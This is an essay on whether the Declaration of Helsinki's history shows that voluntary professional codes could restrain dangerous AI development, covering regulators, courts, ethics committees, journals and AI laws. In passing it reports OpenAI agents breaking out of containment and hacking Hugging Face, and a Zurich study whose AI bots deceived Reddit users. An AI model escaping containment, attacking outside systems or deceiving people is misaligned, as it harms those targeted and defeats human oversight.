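# Can professional research codes restrain dangerous AI development? The evidence of the Declaration of Helsinki

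## The Declaration of Helsinki and the question about AI

The Declaration of Helsinki is a statement of ethical principles for medical research on people. The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of national doctors' associations, adopted it in Helsinki in June 1964 and has revised it eight times since, most recently in October 2024. The declaration covers how researchers should weigh risks, who reviews their plans, how they obtain consent and what they publish.

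No government has signed the Declaration of Helsinki. *The Declaration of Helsinki gets a hometown makeover for its 60th birthday* (Robson, 2024), written by Australia's delegate to the World Medical Association, calls it a guideline with "no international legal implications". Yet *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025) reports that ethics committees, funders and journals all work from it, and the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation refers to its principles.

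This history is unusual for a voluntary text, and it is relevant to artificial intelligence because much of what companies and governments now propose for the most powerful AI systems is also voluntary. If doctors turned a guideline into something that researchers cannot easily ignore, perhaps people who build AI could do the same, though medicine may have had advantages that AI lacks. We can check both possibilities against sixty years of medical experience.

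### From Nuremberg to Helsinki

The Declaration's main ancestor is the Nuremberg Code, ten principles that judges set out in August 1947 in their verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. According to *The Sun Also Rises*, a history of ethics in anatomy, six of the ten came from a memorandum, and the court's medical advisers helped with the rest. Under the Code, experimenters had to obtain consent without force, design their experiments rationally and act for the good of their subjects.

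Germany had research guidelines before the camp experiments. The government issued them in 1931, and the Nuremberg Code derived in part from them, as Lindholm and colleagues note. *The genesis of informed consent in the context of medical research ethics* points out that these guidelines did not stop the experiments and that the Nuremberg Code itself had little effect on research worldwide.

*Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that the Nuremberg Code had no standing in civil international law or in US law, and that it ruled out research on children by making the individual's own consent an absolute condition. The Code also didn't specifically cover doctors who experiment on their own patients, and Kao (2001), in *Revising the Declaration of Helsinki*, gives this gap as the reason the WMA acted.

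National medical associations had founded the WMA in September 1947, weeks after the verdict. It endorsed a resolution on human experimentation in 1954. Its ethics committee published a draft code in 1961, and the final version followed in 1964.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) stressed that its standards were "only a guide to physicians all over the world". Doctors were to compare risks with benefits before starting, keep the risk in proportion to the importance of the aim, and leave research to qualified people. The consent rules depended on whether the experiment was also treatment. If it had no therapeutic value for the person, the doctor needed that person's free consent, normally in writing, and the person could withdraw at any time. If it was also treatment, the doctor should get consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". The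 Declaration contained no rules on ethics committees, registries or publication.

The doctors thus gave themselves more room on consent than the judges had given them. They also got the approval they wanted for their research. According to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*, the Declaration legitimised clinical research and encouraged physicians to try experimental methods where patients might benefit. That probably helped it to spread, since a profession adopts a code more readily when the code also approves of what its members do.

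### What researchers owe under the present text

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is nearly four times as long as the original and a good deal stricter. Researchers may run a study on people only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to those people. They must assess the risks beforehand, take steps to reduce them and keep monitoring them. If the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits, researchers must assess whether to continue, modify or stop. (This is one place where the wording has softened: in the WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2008), physicians in that position had to stop immediately.)

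A research ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States) must approve a study's protocol, or written plan, before the study begins. The committee must be independent enough to resist the researcher and the sponsor, and it must include at least one member of the general public. It can suspend a study that is already running.

Researchers must obtain free consent from anyone able to give it, after explaining in plain language the aims, risks, funding and any conflicts of interest. People may refuse or leave without reprisal. A legal representative decides for people who cannot consent, and researchers may include them only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and burden.

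The remaining core duties concern openness. Researchers must register a study in a public database before they recruit the first participant, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial. They must make negative and inconclusive results public as well as positive ones. Editors should reject reports of research that breached the Declaration.

### Sixty years of revision

These duties accumulated slowly. The ethics committee's powers, for example, grew over almost fifty years. The WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975) introduced the committee for "consideration, comment and guidance", with no power to refuse. The *Declaration of Helsinki* (1989) required it to be independent of the sponsor as well as the investigator. The *Declaration of Helsinki* (2000) added approval "where appropriate" and a right to monitor trials. The WMA did not require approval for every study until 2008, and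 it gave committees the explicit power to suspend a study in 2024.

The table gives one main change for each version. It draws on the successive texts and on a timeline in *The Declaration of Helsinki Proposed Revisions 2024* by Resneck (2024), who chaired the latest revision. Resneck listed no change for 1983 or 1989, but both texts contain one. For example, the WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1983) has a new sentence on children. The placebo sentence is in the *Declaration of Helsinki* (1996), and the notes of 2002 and 2004 are both at the end of the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2004).

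| Year | Place | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Helsinki | First text, as guidance for doctors |
| 1975 | Tokyo | Independent committee comments on each protocol |
| 1983 | Venice | Children who are able to consent must do so, as well as their guardians |
| 1989 | Hong Kong | Committee must be independent of investigator and sponsor |
| 1996 | Somerset West | First sentence on placebos |
| 2000 | Edinburgh | One set of basic principles for all medical research, with or without therapeutic aim |
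| 2002 (note) | Washington | Wider conditions for placebo use |
| 2004 (note) | Tokyo | Researchers must plan for participants' access to treatment after the trial |
| 2008 | Seoul | Public registration of every clinical trial |
| 2013 | Fortaleza | New structure; stronger protection for vulnerable groups; compensation for harm |
| 2024 | Helsinki | Principles extend to everyone involved in medical research |

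The revision of 2000 was the hardest to write. Kuroyanagi (2009), legal adviser to the Japan Medical Association, recounts it in *On the 2008 Revisions to the WMA Declaration of Helsinki*. In 1997 the American Medical Association submitted a draft that abolished the old division between therapeutic and non-therapeutic research. Canada and Israel broadly approved. Japan, Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Sweden objected, partly because some European legal systems attached different liability to the two kinds of research. The WMA withdrew the draft in 1998. A second group produced a similar draft, which nearly half of the ethics committee opposed, and it was also abandoned. A third group finally removed the division while keeping as much of the old wording as it could.

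### Who votes, and for whom

Doctors write the Declaration, and only doctors vote on it. Under the World Medical Association's *Articles and Bylaws* (2023), the full members are national associations of physicians that no government controls. Each has one vote per 10,000 doctors for whom it has paid dues, rounded up, so an association that has paid for 24,900 doctors has three votes. Its delegates must be licensed to practise. A text on medical ethics needs three-quarters of the votes cast, excluding abstentions.

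Outsiders can comment on revisions to the Declaration, but patients, trial participants, drug companies and regulators had no vote on the 2024 revision. That revision took thirty months, during which a workgroup with members from 19 countries held regional meetings from São Paulo to Tokyo and opened two rounds of public comment. Some comments changed the text. Resneck reports that the group considered naming "social value" as a purpose of research but dropped the phrase after people complained that it was vague. According to Retraction Watch's *Declaration of Helsinki revision adds nod to research misconduct*, others noticed that the Declaration did not mention research misconduct, and the group then fixed the omission.

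The vote is not always unanimous. Kuroyanagi writes that the 2008 text passed with the required three-quarters while Brazil and South Africa still opposed its placebo paragraph. The 2024 vote was unanimous, at an assembly with delegates from 50 national associations (World Medical Association, 2024).

The Declaration's intended audience has grown much faster than the group that votes on it. In 1964 the WMA addressed doctors. In 2008 it still addressed physicians "primarily" and encouraged other researchers to adopt the principles. Since 2024 it has said that every individual, team and organisation in medical research should uphold them. Resneck acknowledged that some people question the WMA's authority over non-physicians, and answered that doctors have a duty to research participants whoever is running the study. That is a reasonable moral claim, but it gives the WMA no way to make a drug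 company comply. The WMA has little direct power even over doctors, because the disciplinary procedure in its bylaws covers complaints against member associations, not individual researchers.

### Treaties, statutes, codes and promises

The Declaration of Helsinki is a professional code, a set of rules that members of an occupation make for themselves. A treaty, such as the European convention on human rights in biology and medicine, binds the states that ratify it. A statute binds people and organisations under a legislature's authority, and breaking it has legal consequences. For example, a French statute of 1988 imposed strict liability for purely scientific research on people, so an injured participant did not have to prove anyone's fault.

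A company commitment is weaker still. It is a public promise that a firm can break without legal penalty. On November 9, 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

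The categories can overlap. Legislators can write a professional code into a statute, and a journal or funder can make compliance a condition of publication or funding. So although the Declaration itself is non-binding, a researcher who ignores it may still face consequences.

### Why people argue about restraining AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research that produces them. Dangerous AI development means building or releasing systems that could cause large-scale harm to people outside the project, for example through cyberattacks, help with weapons, or loss of human control. In medicine, the Declaration mainly protects study participants, whom researchers can ask for consent, but AI developers cannot ask everyone a cyberattack might hit.

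Recent evidence supports this worry. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its toughest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Still, until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Those results came eight months apart, while the WMA took thirty months to revise an existing text.

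People disagree about what to do about it, including those who build these systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for legislation that would let governments block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree among themselves on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, an approach closer in spirit to Helsinki, as The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

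Whether any such agreement could hold back a dangerous project depends on three things, and the medical evidence speaks to each of them:

1. Does the code reach the people who decide whether the work goes ahead?
2. Does breaking it cost them anything?
3. Do they still obey it when obeying is expensive?

A professional code can reach doctors more easily than AI developers, because doctors need a licence and often belong to an association, while nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. The World Medical Association (WMA) has almost no power to penalise researchers, so any penalty has to come from a regulator, employer, editor or funder. Ordinary compliance is weak evidence that a code can restrain researchers, since most will follow a rule that demands little of them. Better evidence comes from cases where following the Declaration made a trial slower or more expensive, as in the dispute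 over placebos. The equivalent for an AI company would be holding back a model while a competitor releases one.

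## How the declaration acquired legal and institutional force

The WMA cannot punish researchers, so the Declaration of Helsinki has consequences only where someone with more power chooses to use it. Drug regulators, legislators, a US appeals court and the ethics committees that review studies in advance have all done so. They did not all use the same parts of the text, and some used an old version.

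### Drug regulators and trial data

A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine, and its application depends on data from trials on people. If the regulator refuses data from trials that broke a certain rule, breaking that rule can make the whole trial useless for the application, no matter who wrote the rule.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the Declaration this way for trials outside the United States. A company could run a foreign trial without filing an investigational new drug application, which would have put the trial under FDA rules from the start, and still submit the results later. According to *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (Parker, 2009), a US appeals court ruling, such a trial had to follow either the 1989 version of the Declaration or the host country's own rules, whichever gave participants more protection. In April 2008, the FDA replaced the Declaration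 with Good Clinical Practice, a technical standard that drug regulators and industry had agreed on.

The FDA's condition achieved more than any WMA vote could have. It applied to drug companies, which do not belong to the WMA, and to trials in countries with weak rules of their own. A host country could set stricter rules than the Declaration's, but a company gained nothing, at least on paper, by choosing a country with looser ones.

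European legislators wrote the Declaration into law through the European Union's 2001 directive on clinical trials, whose preamble accepted the consent principles of the 1996 Declaration. The preamble created no duties by itself, but the directive's binding articles covered many of the same points. They required, for example, written consent from a legal representative when a participant could not consent. Member states had until 2004 to pass matching national rules, as directives require. A 2005 directive also cited the 1996 Declaration, as Germany's drug regulator noted in response to *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials* (Skierka and Michels, 2018), a survey of regulators around the world.

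By 2005 the 1996 version was out of date, because the WMA had rewritten the declaration in 2000 and later added two notes. The FDA still cited the 1989 text in early 2008. *The 2008 Declaration of Helsinki* (2010) reports that several institutions chose to cite earlier versions after the quarrels over the 2000 revision. Legislators also have good reason to name a fixed version, because if they cited whatever text was current, an assembly of doctors could change the law in dozens of countries without any parliament's approval.

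Once a law cites the Declaration, the WMA no longer controls which version applies, and a stricter revision takes legal effect only if a regulator or legislature adopts it.

### What regulators meant by "relevant"

Between November 2012 and March 2014, Skierka and Michels reached 93 drug regulators by email and telephone to find out how they used the Declaration in practice. Thirty-two completed the questionnaire, and 30 of them ticked the answer "The Declaration of Helsinki is relevant". The United States and Canada did not, and Canada wrote that it "has not adopted the Declaration of Helsinki".

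This and the other answers Skierka and Michels cite are too weak to support their conclusion that regulators give no other guideline precedence over the Declaration's principles. The question was whether the Declaration bound the regulator, but ticking the box meant only that the Declaration was relevant. An official could tick it whether national law required the Declaration or colleagues only consulted it occasionally. Austria ticked the box but explained under another question that it followed no particular version because the Declaration was not binding. Eight of the thirty also ticked a box for other ethical guidance.

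The thirty countries did not all refer to the same version of the Declaration. Most used the latest, but Namibia and Zimbabwe kept to the text of 2000, Uganda to that of 2002, and Tanzania named four versions going back to 1975. Germany named both the latest version and the one from 1996, along with its Medicines Act and its ordinance on Good Clinical Practice. A company running a trial in Germany therefore had three pieces of law to consider (a statute, an ordinance and a European directive), as well as two editions of the Declaration, which were not law.

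Fifty-one of the regulators whom Skierka and Michels contacted never replied, and ten replied but declined to fill in the form. Most of the ten, including China and Sweden, said they were not the right authority to ask. Switzerland added that the Declaration exists to protect patients, not to regulate the approval of medicines. The thirty regulators who called the Declaration relevant were about a third of those contacted, and regulators who care about it were probably more likely to answer the survey.

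The survey shows that officials in many countries, rich and poor, were willing to say on record that the Declaration counts in their work, even though it is a private association's text that no government has signed. The survey doesn't show that they would reject a trial for breaching the Declaration. When Skierka and Michels asked how regulators prevented abuse of its exception for placebos, only four mentioned rejecting trials. Two of the four were the regulators of Austria and the United States, neither of which treats the Declaration as binding.

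### The Declaration as evidence in court

Judges can also give weight to a text that is not legally binding. The Alien Tort Statute, a US law of 1789, lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over wrongs that violate "the law of nations". Nigerian families used it to sue Pfizer, alleging that the company had tested an antibiotic on their children without consent.

The trial judge dismissed the case. He examined the families' sources one at a time, including the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration and a United Nations treaty, and found that none gave individuals a right to sue that an American court could enforce. In 2009 a divided appeals court reversed him. Parker, writing for the majority, held that the judge should have considered all the evidence together and asked whether the rule was universal, specific and of mutual concern to states. Customary international law consists of rules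 that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, and such a rule seldom comes from a single document. A non-binding declaration can be part of the evidence for one if states go on to act as it recommends.

The majority thought they had. More than 160 states had ratified the treaty without reservation to its ban on experiments without consent, and at least 84 countries required consent in their own laws or regulations. The majority cited the Declaration mainly as a cause of those laws. Parker called it "nonbinding" but wrote that it had "spurred States to regulate human experimentation" since the 1960s, and cited a history of legal changes that followed it in ten countries, including Brazil, China and Japan.

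This is the clearest account of how a professional code can become law, but the ruling was narrow. The court assumed the families' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and decided only that their case could proceed. It limited the rule to large-scale testing without any consent, and excluded a doctor's routine or isolated failures to obtain it. Consent was also the easiest principle to enforce, because every source required it. A lawsuit over the Declaration's placebo provisions, for example, would have had little chance because the WMA had changed them so often.

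Judge Wesley dissented, partly because private organisations are in no position to create law, according to a case summary by CRIN, a children's rights organisation. The majority, however, had relied on what states did after the private organisation issued its declaration. A later decision by the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, was a bigger setback for such claims. In *Kiobel*, it held that customary international law does not recognise corporate liability in these suits, and dismissed the claims against the companies. Families in the position of Pfizer's accusers could no longer count on this route in that court.

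### Ethics committees

A lawsuit comes after the harm. An ethics committee can prevent it, and this makes the committee the Declaration's most practical contribution to restraint.

The committee could only comment in 1975, but it can now refuse a study or suspend one that is running. Under the 2024 text, the protocol it receives must cover the study's aims, methods, expected benefits and risks, funding, conflicts of interest and arrangements for treating or compensating anyone who is harmed. Researchers also need its approval to change the protocol and must send it a final report. Regulators rely heavily on these committees. In the survey by Skierka and Michels, 13 of the 32 named ethics committees as a safeguard against misuse of placebos, more than named any other measure.

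The committee mostly judges documents, so it depends on what researchers tell it. A dishonest sponsor can bypass it entirely. The Nigerian families alleged that officials had backdated an approval letter from a hospital that had no ethics committee when the trial began. The committee has only as much authority as a law or an institution gives it, and outside medicine that can be very little, as a 2025 case at the University of Zurich showed.

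Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the university ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They posted AI-written replies under accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that some of the bots posed as rape survivors, or as Black people opposed to Black Lives Matter. To make the replies more persuasive, the researchers used a separate AI model to guess users' age, race and politics from their posting histories. Their prompt to this model said that the users had given informed consent, although none had.

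An ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. It considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that such assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding". Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to 'stricter review process'* reports that the researchers did not follow the committee's recommendations. They still described the study as approved by the committee.

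A veto would probably have helped, though perhaps not with everything. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would have checked that the risk was no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge was worth the loss of consent. She would also have insisted that the researchers get permission from the forum's moderators, tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. But she admits that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist, which would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category. Reviewers of AI research will meet this problem often, because a protocol describes what the researchers intend and the model may do something else.

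The penalties came after the experiment ended. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The committee promised a stricter process. All this happened because the study had human participants and therefore went to an ethics committee. A company that trains a more capable model usually has no research participants, and its training run does not go before such a committee.

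### Laws that give AI companies' promises legal effect

Frontier AI companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily. These are published policies that specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. California, New York and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them in different ways.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires advanced AI developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law also extends whistleblower protections and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that doesn't comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the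 statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the state can monitor and enforce.

The companies still decide what goes into the framework. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for this approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and government bodies check the claims. A year after the law passed, they still listed basic questions for California to settle, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be.

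California's AI safety law, SB 53, did badly in an early test. AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, notes that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who sponsored the broader bill, thinks the veto was a mistake.

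New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). These developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the public will have no right to see the reports.

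Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, as published by Public.Law, the attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The state can therefore enforce a company's promise to itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That is 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. By contrast, a drug company that could not use its trial data risked losing access to the American market for that drug.

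New York is still setting up the institutions to oversee AI. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

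The European Union's approach is closer to how regulators used the Declaration, because it gives legal weight to one common text. The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act lets companies rely on it to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show compliance some other way.

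The Commission enforces the act's rules on these models through its AI Office. The act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also lets the Commission request that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This is the closest equivalent to the FDA's power over drug companies, but the FDA acts before a drug goes on sale. Neither California nor New York requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model.

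### Whether the code or the law does the work

A sceptic of professional codes could accept all of this and still object that drug companies comply because of the law, not the code. They obey the FDA because they want to sell drugs, and they would obey the same rule if an official had invented it. The history gives this objection some support. Congress required consent in drug research in 1962, two years before the WMA adopted the Declaration, and the consent requirement remained in Good Clinical Practice when the FDA dropped the Declaration in 2008.

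But most legislatures won't act until somebody has written a rule and won people over to it, and the Declaration contributed a great deal to both. Parker found that the US government drew on the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration when it outlawed experiments without consent, and that other countries often took their consent rules from the Declaration. The American regulator has since replaced the Declaration with other guidelines, but it told Skierka and Michels that these refer to the Declaration's principles. Without a shared text, those 84 countries might still have required consent, but probably later and in less similar terms.

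Much of what the laws contain comes from the Declaration, but companies obey them for other reasons. The objection is right on the narrower question of restraint, since the WMA could have kept improving the Declaration for decades without stopping a single trial that a determined sponsor wanted to run. A voluntary code for AI is therefore most useful when it gives legislators a rule they can copy and enforce.

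Existing AI texts contain few rules definite enough for courts to apply. The consent rule fits into one sentence, and the appeals court judged it at least as definite as the ban on piracy. The Paris Call's promise of outside testing "where appropriate" would be too vague to meet such a standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI, but the consensus is that companies should implement and publish safety frameworks, and it leaves open what limits those frameworks should set.

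A doctor who dislikes the Declaration has to persuade three-quarters of the WMA's voters to change it, whereas an AI company can revise its own safety framework if it finds the framework inconvenient. That difference remains even if it is too early to write detailed rules for AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That may be so, and the 1964 Declaration was also vague in places.

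## Journals and conferences that refuse to publish

Medical researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, which gives journal editors power over people whom the World Medical Association (WMA) cannot punish. The WMA tried to use that power fairly early, when its *Declaration of Helsinki 1975* (1975) introduced the rule that reports of experiments that breach its principles "should not be accepted for publication". The WMA kept the rule in 2024, in a paragraph that also gives editors and publishers ethical obligations.

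The rule needed editors willing to apply it. The most influential group of editors is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Van der Weyden (2007), in *The ICMJE and URM*, traces it to a medical secretary in Seattle who was tired of retyping references every time a journal rejected a manuscript. Editors met in Vancouver in 1978 to agree on a common format, and later took up authorship, conflicts of interest and ethics. By 2007 the group had 11 member journals, including The BMJ, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, but no constitution or chair.

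The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) had no authority over journals outside the group. Hundreds of outside editors say they follow its recommendations, but they do so voluntarily. The publication rule therefore depends on the ICMJE's choice to adopt the Declaration and on each editor's choice to follow the ICMJE.

Even so, the threat is serious for an individual researcher. Van der Weyden, who edited the Medical Journal of Australia, updated "publish or perish" to "publish in high impact journals and prosper personally and professionally".

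### What an editor can check

Suppose a team submits a drug trial to a journal that follows the ICMJE. Under the ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants*, the team should have followed the 2024 Declaration and sought approval from an independent ethics committee, and it must be ready to produce the paperwork. If part of the design looks doubtful, the team has to justify it and show that the committee explicitly approved it. The editor may still disagree with the committee. When participants have given informed consent, the article should say so.

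To check registration, the editor compares the date the team first sent the trial's details to a public registry with the date the first participant enrolled. Registration must happen on or before the day of that first enrolment. Authors who follow *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for reporting randomised trials, give the registry's name, the trial's number and the registration date, so the check should take a few minutes.

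Many journals have asked for much less than this. Strech, Metz and Knüppel (2014), in *Do Editorial Policies Support Ethical Research?*, read the author instructions of 123 psychiatry journals and started fake submissions to see what the online forms required. Of these journals, 54% recommended or required ethics review, only 14% required authors to mention the approval in the paper itself, and seven asked for the original document. Sixty-eight journals referred to the ICMJE, but only 11 of them were on its public list of journals that followed its recommendations. These figures are more than a decade old and cover one specialty, but they show how far a journal's submission requirements can fall short of a committee's recommendations.

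A statement of ethics approval is also hard to verify. The European Journal of Anaesthesiology had to retract eight papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthesiologist, over false claims of approval. From 2010 it required authors to give the ethics committee's name and address, its chairperson, the protocol number and the date of approval. Zoccatelli, Tramèr and Elia (2018), in *Identification of ethics committees based on authors’ disclosures*, tested whether these details were useful. They took the 76 articles from 2011 that needed approval, 74 of which declared it, and tried to contact the committees.

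The investigators could identify a committee for 44 of the 74 articles, got an answer for 36 and received confirmation of approval for 24. The other twelve answers were mostly unhelpful. Four committees had trouble with their archives, and two in Austria cited data protection. In a Polish case, the article's first author replied in place of the committee and sent an approval for a different, larger study. So we can't conclude that the other 50 studies lacked approval. But determined investigators, including the journal's own editor-in-chief, could confirm only a third of the claims, and an editor handling many new submissions has far less time to check each one.

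Editors also see papers one at a time, so they are unlikely to notice abuses that show up only across many papers. Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, describe an investigation of one French medical research institute. Its researchers had reported the same ethics approval number in more than 248 papers, on different populations in different countries. Outside scientists who read the published papers started the investigation, which has so far led to more than 70 retractions.

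### The registration deadline of 2005

Editors can check registration more easily than ethics approval because a public registry holds a dated record that anyone can look up. Registration is also the best evidence that editors can change what researchers do.

A company could run several trials of a drug and publish only the flattering ones, and nobody outside would know that the others existed. To address this selective reporting, *Clinical trial registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) announced in September 2004 that all 11 ICMJE journals would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after July 1, 2005. Trials already under way had until September 13, 2005, to register.

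The editors defined their terms tightly. A trial meant any project that assigned people to an intervention or comparison group in order to study cause and effect on health, and they exempted early studies of toxicity. The registry had to be free to search, open to everyone and run by a non-profit organisation. They knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. They expected companies to complain that registration would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors, and answered that greater public confidence would make up for it. (An AI company that had to announce its training runs could make exactly the same complaint.)

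In response, the number of registered trials rose 73% in under five months, from 13,153 on May 20 to 22,714 on October 11, according to Zarin, Tse and Ide's *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005). New registrations peaked in the weeks around the September deadline. The number of treatment trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825 between May and October.

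A US law already required companies to register some trials of drugs for serious conditions, but only those run under an investigational new drug application. The law can't account for the rise in company trials registered outside that system, which Zarin and colleagues counted separately and which went from 77 to 1,348. Scandals over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil had increased public demand for openness and may well have made companies more willing to cooperate, but they don't explain why registrations spiked in mid-September.

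Some companies registered trials without revealing much. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 records of drug and vaccine trials used phrases such as "investigational drug" instead of identifying the product being tested. That spring, the ICMJE (2005) warned that its editors would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. By October, only one of Merck's 184 records was still vague.

Novartis was less forthcoming about the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a trial succeeds. It filled in this field for 8 of the 239 trials it added over the summer. The ICMJE wanted the information, but the registry had made the field optional, and companies evidently paid attention to what someone was going to check. A company that leaves the field blank can later choose whichever measure turns out best.

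The jump was also large partly because thousands of trials that were already running had to register by the same day. Japan's main academic registry had a similar peak in September 2005. According to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, its registrations then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years.

Still, some of the change lasted. When Van der Weyden asked his fellow ICMJE editors in January 2007, they said they now seldom received unregistered trials. He called this "a remarkable change in culture", which was probably true for those 11 journals.

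Several things helped the editors. The most prestigious journals in medicine adopted the same rule on the same day, so an author couldn't escape it by switching from The Lancet to The BMJ. The rule had a deadline and a yes-or-no test. It was also easy to obey, since registering a trial takes a form and some loss of secrecy, and no one had to redesign or abandon a study. The summer of 2005 is therefore strong evidence that editors can make researchers meet an easy requirement, but weak evidence about more burdensome demands.

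### Where the rejected trials went

A prestigious journal that refuses a paper can't stop another journal from publishing it. The BMJ gave researchers access to its submissions so they could find out how often other journals publish papers it has refused.

In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) checked trials that the journal's editors had flagged between 2019 and 2023 as possibly registered too late or not at all. They confirmed the problem in 239 trials and followed the 176 submitted by the end of 2021, which left enough time for researchers to publish them elsewhere.

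Of those 176 trials, 146 were registered after enrolment began, 23 were not registered anywhere and seven were in a registry that the ICMJE doesn't accept. The median delay for the late registrations was 193 days after the first participant enrolled, by which time a team may have seen enough data to know which outcome to emphasise.

Journals eventually published 155 of the 176, or 88%. Ninety-six of these appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE recommendations, which should have ruled them out. Of the 155 papers, 138 went to journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), so most were not in obscure outlets. The BMJ itself published one. Its editors accepted the researchers' explanation that they had tried to register in time but had entered a wrong email address.

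Readers of the published papers would rarely have noticed a problem. Only 24 of the 155 acknowledged the registration fault. Another ten gave both dates and left readers to work it out, and the remaining 121 did neither.

The BMJ could not rely on what authors told it, either. In 2021 it added an optional question to its submission form asking whether the trial was prospectively registered. Blanco and colleagues looked at 110 trials that had registered late. Authors had answered the question for 72 of them, and wrongly said yes for 60. Some of these wrong answers were probably honest mistakes, because US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, and some researchers seem to think that ethics approval counts as registration.

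The researchers followed trials that editors had already flagged, so their figures don't measure how common late registration is. They also studied submissions to only one journal, partly during the covid-19 pandemic, when editors elsewhere may have been more lenient. There was some improvement over time, as trials submitted from 2021 onwards had lower odds of a registration fault than earlier ones, and published papers disclosed the fault more often than in an earlier study of BMJ submissions (15% against 2.9%). Trials with a declared source of funding also had lower odds of a fault than those without one.

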